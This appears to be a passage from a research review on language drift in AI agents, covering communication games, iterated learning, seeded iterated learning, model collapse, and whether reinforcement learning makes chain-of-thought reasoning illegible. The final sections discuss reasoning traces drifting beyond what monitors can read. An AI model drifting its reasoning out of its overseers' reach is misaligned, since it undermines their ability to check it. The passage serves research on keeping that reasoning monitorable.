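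Two instructors that make the same mistake can be worse than one. Suppose each sends the right message for its own task 32% of the time. With instructor A alone, the executor keeps the human meaning, because 0.32 + 0.7 is more than 1. With both, θ_A is 0.32 and θ_B is 0.68, and the meaning reverses. The executor learns from both instructors at once, so it changes before either of them has improved much. In Proposition 2, the opposition between the tasks protects the meaning, and adding instructors doesn't provide that opposition.

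In practice, researchers can get identical instructors by copying a pretrained one. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The tasks must be exact opposites with equal weight, each agent must have a single parameter, and training must follow the exact slopes. The executor must also start with the human meaning, because if it starts below ½, the same process drives it to the reversed meaning.

### The strategy game under several sets of rules

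Jacob and colleagues then tried multitask training in MiniRTS, where real tasks only partly conflict. Their human data consisted of 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions from 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. The agents first learned to imitate these players, then trained on wins and losses under several sets of rules. Each set of rules had its own instructor. All the instructors started as copies of the same pretrained instructor and shared one executor.

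The rules differ in how well each type of unit fights the others. Under the original rules, swordsmen are especially effective against spearmen, but in one variant spearmen have the advantage. An executor that builds spearmen whenever it reads "swordman" may therefore do better under one set of rules and worse under another.

To test for drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. The table gives win rates under the original rules. The multitask executor had also trained on two variants.

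| Executor | Training | With its own instructor | With the imitation instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Standard | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Multitask | Standard | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Single-task | Three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Multitask | Three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

With the imitation instructor, the multitask executor's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than the single-task executor's after standard training and 8 points higher after longer training. But standard training meant 15,000 games for each set of rules, so the multitask executor played 45,000 games and the single-task one 15,000. When both had played 45,000, their win rates were 60.7% and 59.2%. That difference could easily be chance, since each rate comes from only 2,000 test games.

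Three further tests paired the executors with instructors trained under rules that neither executor had seen. After 45,000 games each, the multitask executor led by 2.4, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Multitask training therefore seems to help beyond the extra practice, but by much less than 12 points.

Multitask training also didn't remove the drift. Jacob and colleagues found that the summed probability of building the wrong unit was 2.98 for the single-task executor and still 1.98 for the multitask one. The gap between the two instructors in the table also grew with longer training, from 17 to 28 points for the single-task executor and from 16 to 23 for the multitask one. Some of that gap reflects strategy, because the imitation instructor hadn't learned to win, but drift may account for some of the increase.

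Sharing an executor can also reduce performance somewhat. With their own instructors, the multitask agents did better than the single-task agents under three of the four sets of rules tested. Under the fourth, they won 79.4% of games, compared with 82.2% for the single-task agents, and longer training widened the gap to 8 percentage points.

### A population can drift together

The main objection to population training is that partners who learn together can change their language together. If every agent swaps the words "hat" and "ball", task reward doesn't fall, however many agents there are. A larger population makes such a change harder to start, because a sender that changes alone will confuse its partners. But copies of one pretrained model have the same weaknesses in English and are under the same training pressures, so they may well change in the same direction.

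The right test is to pair agents from populations that were trained separately. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) did this with agents that send each other line drawings. The receiver had to pick the image of the right kind from ten, so chance accuracy was 10%. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and stopped training each group when its members reached 95% accuracy with one another on handwritten digits, or 60% on small photographs.

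| Images | Agents per group | Accuracy within the group at the end of training | Accuracy with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Agents in a large group can learn to communicate with agents they haven't trained with, although an agent trained only with itself scored just as well when tested within its own group. Accuracy with unfamiliar agents also depended on how the training partners were arranged. It rose far more slowly when one receiver trained with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, than when everyone trained with everyone. Kim suggests that the whole group adapts to the quirks of the central agent. Agarwal and colleagues used this kind of arrangement, with one central agent and three partners.

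A drawing can resemble the thing it stands for, and Kim found that drawings from larger groups looked more like the images. Separate groups can therefore arrive at similar drawings on their own. Nothing about the sound or spelling of "hat" suggests a hat, so language agents have to get their common reference from pretraining. Also, agents that unfamiliar partners can understand aren't necessarily understandable to people, and even the largest groups' drawings still looked highly abstract to humans.

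A population can also succeed without a common language. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained five speakers to identify one of ten photographs of faces with a single symbol out of 100, and five listeners to pick out the photograph from that symbol. The listeners chose correctly 88.5% of the time, yet the chance that two speakers used the same symbol for the same scene was only 13.8%. Each listener had learned every speaker's code. This was possible partly because the speakers used different sets of symbols, and a language model's much larger vocabulary leaves far more room for separate sets.

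Agreement among the ten agents rose to 68.4% when they all took turns speaking and listening, and to 82.7% when listeners also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Imitation did little when roles stayed fixed, with agreement at 18.9%. Toquebiau and colleagues explain that an agent that will soon have to speak benefits from copying what has worked for others. They also found that success fell when pairs stayed together longer before changing partners.

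*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports a similar convergence in groups of only three agents, where each agent could talk to any other. After 100 episodes, 44% of the successful exchanges were misunderstandings, in which the agents coordinated although the receiver hadn't understood what the sender meant. After 5,000 episodes, the figure was 6%. The groups also recovered when a fourth agent joined, but all the agents could keep learning, which makes this an easier test than talking to a stranger without further training.

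### Size and diversity

Larger populations don't reliably produce better languages. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs to pick out a photograph from 1,024. Average accuracy on new photographs was 89.0%, 91.1% and 90.7% for celebrities, and 96.1%, 95.8% and 95.3% for a more varied collection. The best of ten separately trained pairs beat the population of 50 on both collections, though only slightly on the celebrities. Populations did better when the most successful speaker in a sample regularly taught the others, which raised the accuracy of the 50 pairs to 92.8% on the celebrities and 96.7% on the varied collection.

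Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, suspected that such populations were too uniform. They first confirmed that adding identical learners brought no improvement. Then they made some agents learn faster than others by giving each agent its own probability of updating after a game. When learning speeds varied, increasing the population from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each made the speakers' languages almost identical. A measure of how regularly messages reflect the properties of objects also rose by 22%. But these larger populations did no better than the best group of two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen learning speeds.

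Training worked best when speakers learned fast and listeners learned slowly. This agrees with the single-task button game, where an instructor that learned fast enough preserved the human meaning. Rita and colleagues suspect that having unequal numbers of speakers and listeners also has an effect partly because it changes how fast each side learns, which would apply to the groups of three in the visual dialogues.

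All the agents in these studies of population size and diversity started without human language, so the experiments test whether a population invents a better code, not whether pretrained agents keep the language they already have. Even if a population of 50 doesn't help agents invent a code, it could still slow the spread of "punk" among agents that know English. The results do, however, give reason to doubt that simply adding identical partners will help.

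There is less evidence from populations that use natural language. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) attribute earlier populations' weak results with unfamiliar partners to their fixed membership. They instead built their population up step by step, and report that in two picture games their agents did better than all previous methods with both familiar partners and people.

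The most direct way to keep pretrained agents from drifting together is to include a partner that can't drift. Suppose one receiver in four is a frozen copy trained only on human text. If the sender and the other three receivers swap "hat" and "ball", messages with those words fail in a quarter of games, so the swap doesn't earn full reward. The frozen partner has to be there from the beginning, because once the other three have swapped, a sender that returns to English on its own will succeed with only one receiver in four. The sender may also learn messages that work on the frozen copy but not on people, as happened in the picture game, so testing should use a different frozen model that wasn't used in training.

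## Iterated learning

Iterated learning replaces agents over time. Each new agent learns the language from its predecessor's output, so a habit lasts only if a new agent can learn it. A frozen partner, by contrast, never learns a private code but also never improves at the task.

*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews experiments in which people communicated by drawing. When the same two people played together repeatedly, their drawings simplified into symbols that outsiders found hard to read. When each drawing went to somebody new, the drawings became more detailed and looked more like the things they stood for.

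### The learning bottleneck

Simon Kirby introduced a computer model of this process in 2001. The first learner sees some utterances, infers a language that could have produced them, and uses it to write new utterances for the next learner, who does the same. Each learner sees only a limited sample of the language, and this limit, called the learning bottleneck, favours rules over exceptions. A learner can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it everywhere, but an exception is lost unless the learner sees it.

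Kirby and colleagues describe a test of this with people. Participants learned made-up names for pictures of moving shapes. Three shapes, three colours and three movements gave 27 combinations. The first set of names was random. Each participant learned the names of some of the pictures and then named all of them, and the next participant learned some of those answers. In one chain of participants, the names had developed regular parts by the tenth person. "La-" meant blue, "-ki-" meant triangle and "-plo" meant bouncing, so a bouncing blue triangle was a "lakiplo".

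A rough calculation shows how strong this filter is. Suppose each name has a 50% chance of reaching the next participant. An arbitrary name survives ten generations only if it is in every sample, and the probability of that is (½)^10, or 0.1%. A prefix for "blue" occurs in nine names, so a participant misses it completely only 0.2% of the time, and it has a 98% chance of surviving all ten generations. (This assumes that one example is enough to learn a prefix, which is generous.)

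Iterated learning preserves English only if the learners are already biased towards it, because the bottleneck itself doesn't favour English. If a sender always writes "punk" for "child", a newcomer will easily learn the habit because it is regular, whereas English has plenty of exceptions that a newcomer could miss.

### Why the learners' preferences decide the outcome

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled how a language changes as it passes through a chain of learners. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to every possible language before it hears anything. It updates this prior on the utterances it hears, using Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random according to the resulting probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over many generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given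 language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first speaker spoke.

Suppose two languages differ in one word. Speakers of the first say "child" 90% of the time and "punk" 10% of the time, and speakers of the second do the reverse. Each learner starts with a 90% prior on the first language and hears one utterance. If a learner hears "punk", the two languages are equally likely (0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second), so it chooses each half the time. If it hears "child", it chooses the first language 98.8% of the time.

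The chance of switching from "punk" to "child" in one generation is therefore 0.1 × 0.988 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549, and the chance of switching the other way is 0.061. Griffiths and Kalish show that in a two-language chain, the long-run share of one language is the chance of switching to it divided by the sum of the two switching chances. The long-run share of "child" is 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.061) = 0.90, which equals its prior.

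The table shows two chains. In one, the learners have this prior but the first speaker says "punk". In the other, the learners have no preference and the first speaker says "child".

| Generation | Speaks "child": prior of 90%, first speaker says "punk" | Speaks "child": no preference, first speaker says "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 55% | 82% |
| 2 | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | 85% | 63% |
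| 5 | 89% | 55% |
| 10 | 90% | 51% |

Learners who prefer English recover it within a few generations, even from a speaker who has drifted, but learners with no preference lose it even when the first speaker used it correctly. Hearing more utterances slows both the recovery and the loss but doesn't prevent either.

The result is different if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. With a prior of 92% for "child", such a learner would choose "child" even after hearing "punk", so "punk" would disappear. With a prior of 85%, it would adopt whichever word it heard. Kirby and colleagues report that learners who lean towards the most probable language generally exaggerate the prior, and more so when they see less data, so a weak preference can produce a strong pattern.

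Neural networks can show this effect too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which 300 generations of ten small networks each learned words for quantities. The networks learned monotone words slightly more easily. A monotone expression such as "at least three" stays true as the number grows, unlike "an even number of". The words started with random meanings, but later generations came to produce monotone ones.

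### Choosing the new student

Lu and colleagues based seeded iterated learning (SIL) on this theory. In SIL, the new learner, called the student, learns from an agent called the teacher. They considered three ways to create the student.

The first option is to start each student from random weights, as earlier work on invented languages did. Such a network has no bias toward English, so the theory predicts that the chain will lose it, as in the right-hand column of the table. The second is to start each student as a fresh copy of the pretrained model, which does have that bias. Lu and colleagues tried this and found that the task score soon stopped rising, because each reset discarded what the agents had learned about the task. They therefore chose a third option, in which the first student starts as a copy of the pretrained model and each later student starts from the previous student's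 weights.

This choice keeps progress on the task but weakens the theoretical guarantee. Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires every learner to have the same prior. In SIL, each student's prior includes whatever earlier students learned, so the prior can move away from English a little at a time.

Lu and colleagues also rely on *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016), which shows that iterated learning ordinarily loses the original language, but that a slight, steady increase in the length of training sessions can preserve it. To see why, suppose the chance that a learner acquires the wrong language falls exponentially with the number of examples *m*, as e^(−cm). If *m* stays fixed, every generation faces the same risk, and an error eventually becomes almost certain. If generation *t* instead gets (2/c) ln *t* examples, its risk is 1/*t*², and the risks from the hundredth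 generation onwards add up to only about 1%.

SIL doesn't use growing sessions. Lu and colleagues note that the theory assumes perfect Bayesian learners, whereas a neural network may overfit if trained longer on a limited set of tasks. They present the theory as an intuition that guided SIL's design, not as proof that it works.

### One generation of SIL

The procedure starts with a sender and a receiver that have both learned from human text. These are the first students. Each generation then has six steps:

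1. Copy the student sender and the student receiver. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together on the task reward for k₁ updates. This is ordinary reward training, so their language can drift.
3. Give the teacher sender a series of task inputs and record its messages. It always writes the word it considers most probable, which is called greedy sampling.
4. Train the student sender to imitate these messages for k₂ updates. The student still has the weights it had before step 2.
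5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the task for k₂′ updates, so that it adapts to the sender's new language.
6. Discard the teachers and start again from step 1.

The student sender learns about the task only from the teacher's messages, never directly from the task reward. The procedure uses no human text after pretraining.

Kirby's model creates a bottleneck by showing each learner only a few examples. Lu and colleagues instead limit the number of imitation updates, because a network trained for long enough can memorise its teacher's oddities. In the translation game they used k₁ = 4,000, k₂ = 200 and k₂′ = 300, so each student sender had a twentieth as many updates as its teacher.

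### The toy game

Lu and colleagues first tried SIL in a game with 3,125 objects, each with five properties that can take five values. The sender has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and describes an object in five words. The receiver has to name all five values. The language score is the share of words that match the intended language.

The agents saw correct descriptions of only ten objects during pretraining. When they saw more, they solved the whole game in the intended language and didn't drift. If the ten objects were chosen at random, two or three of the 25 words would never have appeared in the descriptions. After pretraining, the agents scored about 65% on both the task and the language. They then trained on the task reward with 30 other objects, and Lu and colleagues tested them on the remaining 3,100 or so.

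Every method reached 100% on the 30 training objects. On the new objects, SIL with k₁ = 1,000 and k₂ = k₂′ = 400 clearly had the highest task and language scores. Unprotected agents and agents trained with supervised self-play (S2P) also improved on both, but their task scores were higher than their language scores, so some of their successes came from wrong words that the receiver had learned to interpret. S2P's language score also became unstable late in training, possibly because the agents overfitted the ten labelled objects.

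SIL worked best with a moderate k₁. If k₁ is too small, imitation interrupts each teacher before it has learned much about the task. If k₁ is too large, the teacher's language has already drifted by the time the student copies it. The student needed enough imitation updates to learn from the teacher, but a very high number did no harm. This was surprising, because a student that copies its teacher too closely should also copy the drift.

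Lu and colleagues then trained the student to imitate the teacher's full probability distribution over words, rather than the words the teacher chose, by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. With this change, more imitation did lower the language score.

This may be because greedy sampling undoes any change that hasn't yet become the teacher's first choice. Suppose that after reward training, the teacher gives "child" a probability of 55% and "punk" 45%. Under greedy sampling, its message contains "child", so the student learns nothing about "punk", however long it trains. A student that copies the full distribution learns to write "punk" 45% of the time, and the next teacher starts from there.

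Conversely, if "punk" reaches 55%, the greedy messages contain only "punk", and the student learns the new word more firmly than the teacher did. By this reasoning, k₁ has to be short enough that few new words have passed 50% when the teacher writes its messages. Lu and colleagues didn't measure this, but it fits their finding that long reward phases are harmful.

### The translation game

The toy language has no ambiguity and no rare words, so the translation game is a harder test. The table shows scores averaged over five runs, each taken at the point where that run's German score was highest.

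| Method | German | English | NLL | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Frozen sender | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| No protection | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

SIL raised the German score by 12.6 points, about twice the frozen sender's gain, and left the English score unchanged. It even beat the unprotected agents at the task by 1.2 points. A possible reason comes from the toy game, where a more regular language helped agents handle objects they hadn't trained on.

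SIL improved task performance more than S2P did, but S2P preserved slightly more of the meaning, with image retrieval 2 percentage points higher. That difference is large relative to the variation between runs.

NLL improved by 11% according to the main text and 14% according to the table, and in most generations the student's messages had a lower NLL than its teacher's. Lu and colleagues take the second result as evidence that imitation filters out irregular language. But greedy sampling would lower NLL even if the English hadn't become more fluent, because a student that sees only the teacher's most probable words learns to use the most common ones too often, like the bargaining agent that nearly always wrote "book".

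Such narrowing would also explain SIL's main weakness, a much higher RealNLL than S2P's.

The SIL sender also garbled rare words. It described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad", and a man cooking on a black grill as "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". These examples come from a small set of samples, but the repeated fragment "data" is what we would expect if a teacher used a regular filler for words it hadn't learned. The bottleneck removes irregular errors, and this one may have been regular enough to pass through.

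The 22 human judges gave SIL only modest support. When they could see the French sentence, they preferred SIL's English to the original sender's 60% of the time and to S2P's 63% of the time. When they saw only the English, they preferred SIL's to the original sender's 41% of the time and to S2P's 62% of the time. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. In the English-only condition, the judges preferred a human caption to SIL's 98% of the time.

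SIL also has to keep running, because the English score fell as soon as Lu and colleagues went back to the task reward alone. Each round of imitation had been removing new drift, and the agents hadn't settled into a stable form of English that also served the task.

### Adding human text to the teacher

SIL avoids human text, which is convenient but leaves nothing to correct a gradual narrowing of the language. S2P trains on human text at every update, but its English collapsed late in training. In their follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues combined the two as supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), which differs from SIL only in training the teacher on the S2P loss instead of the task loss alone.

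The student is still trained only to imitate the teacher's messages. Human text therefore limits how far the teacher can drift, and the student is never trained on two losses that may conflict.

In the translation game, SSIL reached about the same German score as S2P and SIL. It had the highest final English score and the best NLL, and it didn't collapse. Its RealNLL was better than SIL's but worse than S2P's. Greedy imitation may narrow the language, which would help explain the remaining gap, since SSIL's student also learns from greedy messages.

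Lu and colleagues also tried training the student on a mixture of the human text and the teacher's messages. This was unstable and very sensitive to the proportions, and even the best mixture did worse than SSIL. They suggest that imitation works as a filter only when the student learns from one consistent language. In this experiment, the human text was translated talks and the teacher's messages were captions, so the student had to imitate two rather different kinds of English. Mixing might work better with human captions.

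Unlike SIL, SSIL needs the pretraining text throughout training. This matters little to researchers who did the pretraining themselves, since they usually have the text. It can be a problem for those who start from someone else's model, because its training data may not be public.

### Resetting without imitation

Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al.), which did well in the anchoring comparison, solves a similar problem without a teacher or a student. It can reset the sender repeatedly without stalling the task score because each reset returns to the running average of the sender's weights, not all the way to the pretrained model.

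The more slowly the average moves, the further back a reset goes. Suppose each update moves the average 0.01% of the way towards the current weights. After 23,000 updates, the pretrained weights still make up 0.9999^23,000, or about 10%, of the average. The rest comes from later weights, with the most recent counting most. A reset therefore erases only some of what the sender has learned.

In SIL, task knowledge reaches the student through the teacher's messages, so a change survives only if it appears in those messages and the student can learn it quickly. Elastic Reset has no such filter because it averages the weights directly, but it is much simpler to add to an existing training run, since it needs no generated text and no second round of training for the receiver. Noukhovitch and colleagues also applied it to larger tasks than SIL's, including one in which a language model learned to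 write positive film reviews.

### What large models lose when they learn from themselves

SIL's imitation step is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from text that it or a close copy has written. In large language models, repeated self-training can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) links this to the Bayesian result. Small biases in a language model grow from one generation to the next, so the text comes to reflect those biases instead of people's preferences.

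Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, measured which parts of a language are lost first. They started with 50,000 passages of human text and two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and used no task reward. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Because the weights were reset each time, any loss could carry over only through the text.

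Guo and colleagues tracked 50 types of sentence construction in LLaMA-2's text and found that rare ones disappeared first. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was the dog that barked", lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7.

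Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" was still correct 94% of the time in the tenth. The bottleneck from Kirby's model has the same effect in a large network, where an exception survives if it is common enough.

The table shows how LLaMA-2's language changed. The first measure is the correlation between similarity in meaning and similarity in grammatical form, so a high score means that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar grammar. The second, COGS, tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words. For the last column, Guo and colleagues kept only the best 70% of passages in each generation.

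| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, best passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between meaning and form | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy | 34% | 39% | 21% | 41% |
| Regular word forms, English | 62% | 69% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular word forms, German | 48% | 53% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 71% | 77% | 91% | 79% |

Self-training first made the language more systematic, then less so. Guo and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding about people. Transmission alone favours whatever is easiest to learn, and the easiest language uses the same few expressions for everything, so only the need to communicate keeps different meanings distinct.

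To test this, they had a larger model score each passage on whether the model could recover information from it, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Keeping the best-scoring passages preserved the link between meaning and form, while keeping a random 70% didn't help (0.33).

The early rise is the less certain part of the result. To show that it didn't come only from cleaning up messy data, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They also caution that the match between this kind of training and the Bayesian theory is an analogy supported by experiments, not a mathematical equivalence. The loss of rare forms is easier to accept, though part of it comes from the sampling settings, which favoured common words from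 the start. They found that the changes came sooner when the settings favoured common words more strongly.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) raises the same concern for models that write in many languages and notes that learning from limited data always involves some convergence.

In SIL, imitation removes some of the drift that the task reward causes, but it can also cause drift towards common words and regular forms. Lu and colleagues found better NLL, worse RealNLL and trouble with rare words, which fits this account, although they didn't count rare forms directly.

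The filtering experiment also suggests an improvement to SIL. Guo and colleagues' judge was a separate model that never changed, so the writer couldn't develop a private code with it. SIL has no such check, because the teacher's messages only have to work for a receiver trained alongside the teacher. A fixed reader could score the messages between steps 3 and 4, and the student would then imitate only those the reader interpreted correctly. A message that used "punk" for "child" would fail this test even if the teacher used the word consistently.

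A filter can't bring back a form that the model has stopped using. Even when a filter kept the best passages, the share of regular forms in English rose from 62% to 71%. Human text can restore lost forms, and Guo and colleagues cite evidence that models avoid collapse when researchers add generated text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it. To see whether a training run needs human text, researchers can calculate RealNLL separately for common and rare words, because a rise only in the rare ones may hardly change the overall average.

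## Whether chains of thought drift in the same way

In the communication games, much of the drift came from two networks adapting to each other. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought for itself, so one network is both sender and receiver. It could still swap the meanings of "hat" and "ball" in its chain of thought without losing reward, as long as it read them back the same way. But the same weights also have to read the question and write the answer in ordinary English, so the swap would have to apply only inside the chain of thought. A mismatch between agents, where one had to work out what the other's mistakes meant, may have led to "punk" being used for "child". A single network is less likely to have this kind of mismatch.

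The model also starts with much stronger English. The translation agents learned English from a collection of talks, while a current model is trained on far more text, of many kinds. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, translation agents with better pretraining drifted less.

The remaining difference makes drift more likely. In the games, researchers could freeze the receiver so that messages had to stay readable to it. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't read the chain of thought, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can understand it. In practice, though, the scorer sometimes sees the chain of thought. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that scored the results could also see the chains of thought,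 and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake. A company's models may therefore write readable chains of thought partly because of training pressure that the company didn't intend.

### What each kind of training permits

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They imagine a model that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, and then gives the correct answer. They mix this model with the starting model, using the starting model with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and the imagined one otherwise. As *n* grows, the expected reward never falls below its starting value, but the probability of every ordinary chain of thought shrinks towards zero. The KL divergence from human language to the mixture therefore grows without limit.

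Supervised training on written solutions limits how far a model can drift from human language. A model that gave those solutions almost no probability would have a very high loss, so a run that keeps lowering its loss can't move arbitrarily far from them, and they are a fixed distance from human language. But the limit may be too high to matter, because its formula includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If each word of a 200-word text were twice as likely in human language, that ratio would be 2^200, or about 10^60. The two theorems distinguish finite from infinite drift, but don't show that supervised training keeps drift small.

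They also don't show that RLVR causes drift. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, reward training only has to make the successful behaviour more frequent. A model that can't solve the task has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing with it.

### Three small models and a set of school problems

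To test this, Sullivan and Koller took three small models that had received only pretraining (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and trained them on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. These problems are hard enough for such weak models that they can stand in for the new tasks larger models face, and they come with written solutions for supervised training.

The researchers searched for the best settings for each model under each kind of training, then repeated the best run with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. From each run they kept the checkpoint that did best on 128 held-out problems.

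| Model | Before training, first answer | Before training, last answer | After RLVR | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The table has two columns for the untrained models because they generated new questions after answering, and the program scored only the last answer. The first column covers only cases with more than one answer, so the two columns can be added. Qwen could solve about 61% of the problems before RLVR, and roughly two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had much more to learn.

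Sullivan and Koller couldn't calculate the KL divergence from human language, so they measured legibility instead. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the opening part, without the question, to three other small models. These models had to guess the answer the original model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. For example, if a chain of thought breaks off after working out that some notebooks cost $12 and some pens $4, another model can guess that the answer will be 16.

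The next table compares the two kinds of training. Each figure is the area between their legibility curves, and a negative figure means readers found the RLVR traces harder to follow. Llama and Gemma were more accurate after supervised training, and Qwen after RLVR, so the researchers also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. In the last two rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model under the same kind of training.

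| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other runs | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other runs | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Each area is probably the sum of the gaps at all ten cuts. Otherwise, 0.56 would require a huge gap even near the start of a trace, where hardly any reader can guess the answer. If they are sums, −0.24 is an average gap of only two or three percentage points.

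The pattern fits the hypothesis. RLVR traces were less legible for the two models that had to learn something new, and about equally legible for the one that didn't. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it solved so few problems that the reward rarely changed its weights.

Three models are little evidence for a general rule, though, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than how new the task was. The comparison also uses supervised models as the baseline, rather than the models before training. The supervised models learned from clear, step-by-step solutions, so some of the gap may exist because supervised training made traces clearer, rather than because RLVR made them worse.

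The traces are still readable English. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with RLVR wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. Sullivan and Koller count this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could equally be careless wording. They acknowledge that nothing in these runs is as strange as some excerpts from frontier models.

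The researchers also checked whether the models used their own traces. A model's probability of giving its answer generally rose as it saw more of its trace. When the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, that probability fell by 0.3 to 0.9 on average in the RLVR runs. The traces therefore contained information specific to each problem.

### Whether separate runs develop separate dialects

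Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were worse at reading each other's traces than runs with supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, even a closely related model couldn't be relied on to monitor another's reasoning. Such drift would match the older games, where separately trained agents often failed to understand each other.

However, the result has a simpler explanation. All the supervised runs imitated the same written solutions, so they shared a style, and RLVR traces may just be harder for any reader. If each run had its own dialect, it should read its own traces better than the other runs do. Having each run guess from its own partial traces would test this, but in the published comparison, only the other four runs guess from a run's traces.

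### Whether limiting drift limits reward

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, which has the most serious practical implication, states that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers will have to accept increasing drift to keep making models more capable.

The proof depends on measuring drift as KL(human‖model), which is infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write. People sometimes write wrong answers, but the best possible model always answers correctly, so it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. It has therefore drifted infinitely far, and any model with finite drift can increase its reward by moving slightly towards the best model. By this measure, a model that wrote exactly like a person but never made a mistake would have infinite drift.

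The question for monitoring is what happens to the chain of thought. Consider a model that writes the traces people write when they reach a given answer, but reaches the correct answer more often:

p(trace, answer) = p_model(answer) × p_human(trace | answer).

Suppose people solve a problem correctly 80% of the time. In 79% of attempts their reasoning is sound and their answer is right, in 1% their reasoning is sound but they slip at the end and get the answer wrong, in 19% their reasoning is flawed and their answer is wrong, and in 1% their reasoning is flawed but their answer is right by luck. The table shows what happens as the model becomes more accurate.

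| Correct answers | Drift in traces and answers together | Drift in traces alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 99.99% | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| 99.9999% | 2.26 | 0.39 |

The combined drift grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but the drift in the traces never exceeds 0.39. All of the drift in the traces comes from the model making fewer mistakes, as the share of flawed traces falls from 20% to just over 1%. Every trace is still one that a person might write. Sullivan and Koller assume that people have some chance of writing any trace with any answer, so the drift in the traces always stays finite.

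They anticipate part of this objection, acknowledging that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers. But they argue that changing the answers while the traces stay the same is itself language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, most human traces are flawed. If a model wrote those flawed traces and followed them with correct answers, the traces would no longer mean what they used to.

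In one of their Gemma traces, for example, the model had to work out how many friends Lily and Amy have together if Lily has made 50 and Amy has made 20 more than Lily. The model wrote that Lily's total was "50 + 50 = 100", added 20, and correctly answered 120. Read literally, the trace is false, because Lily has only 50 friends.

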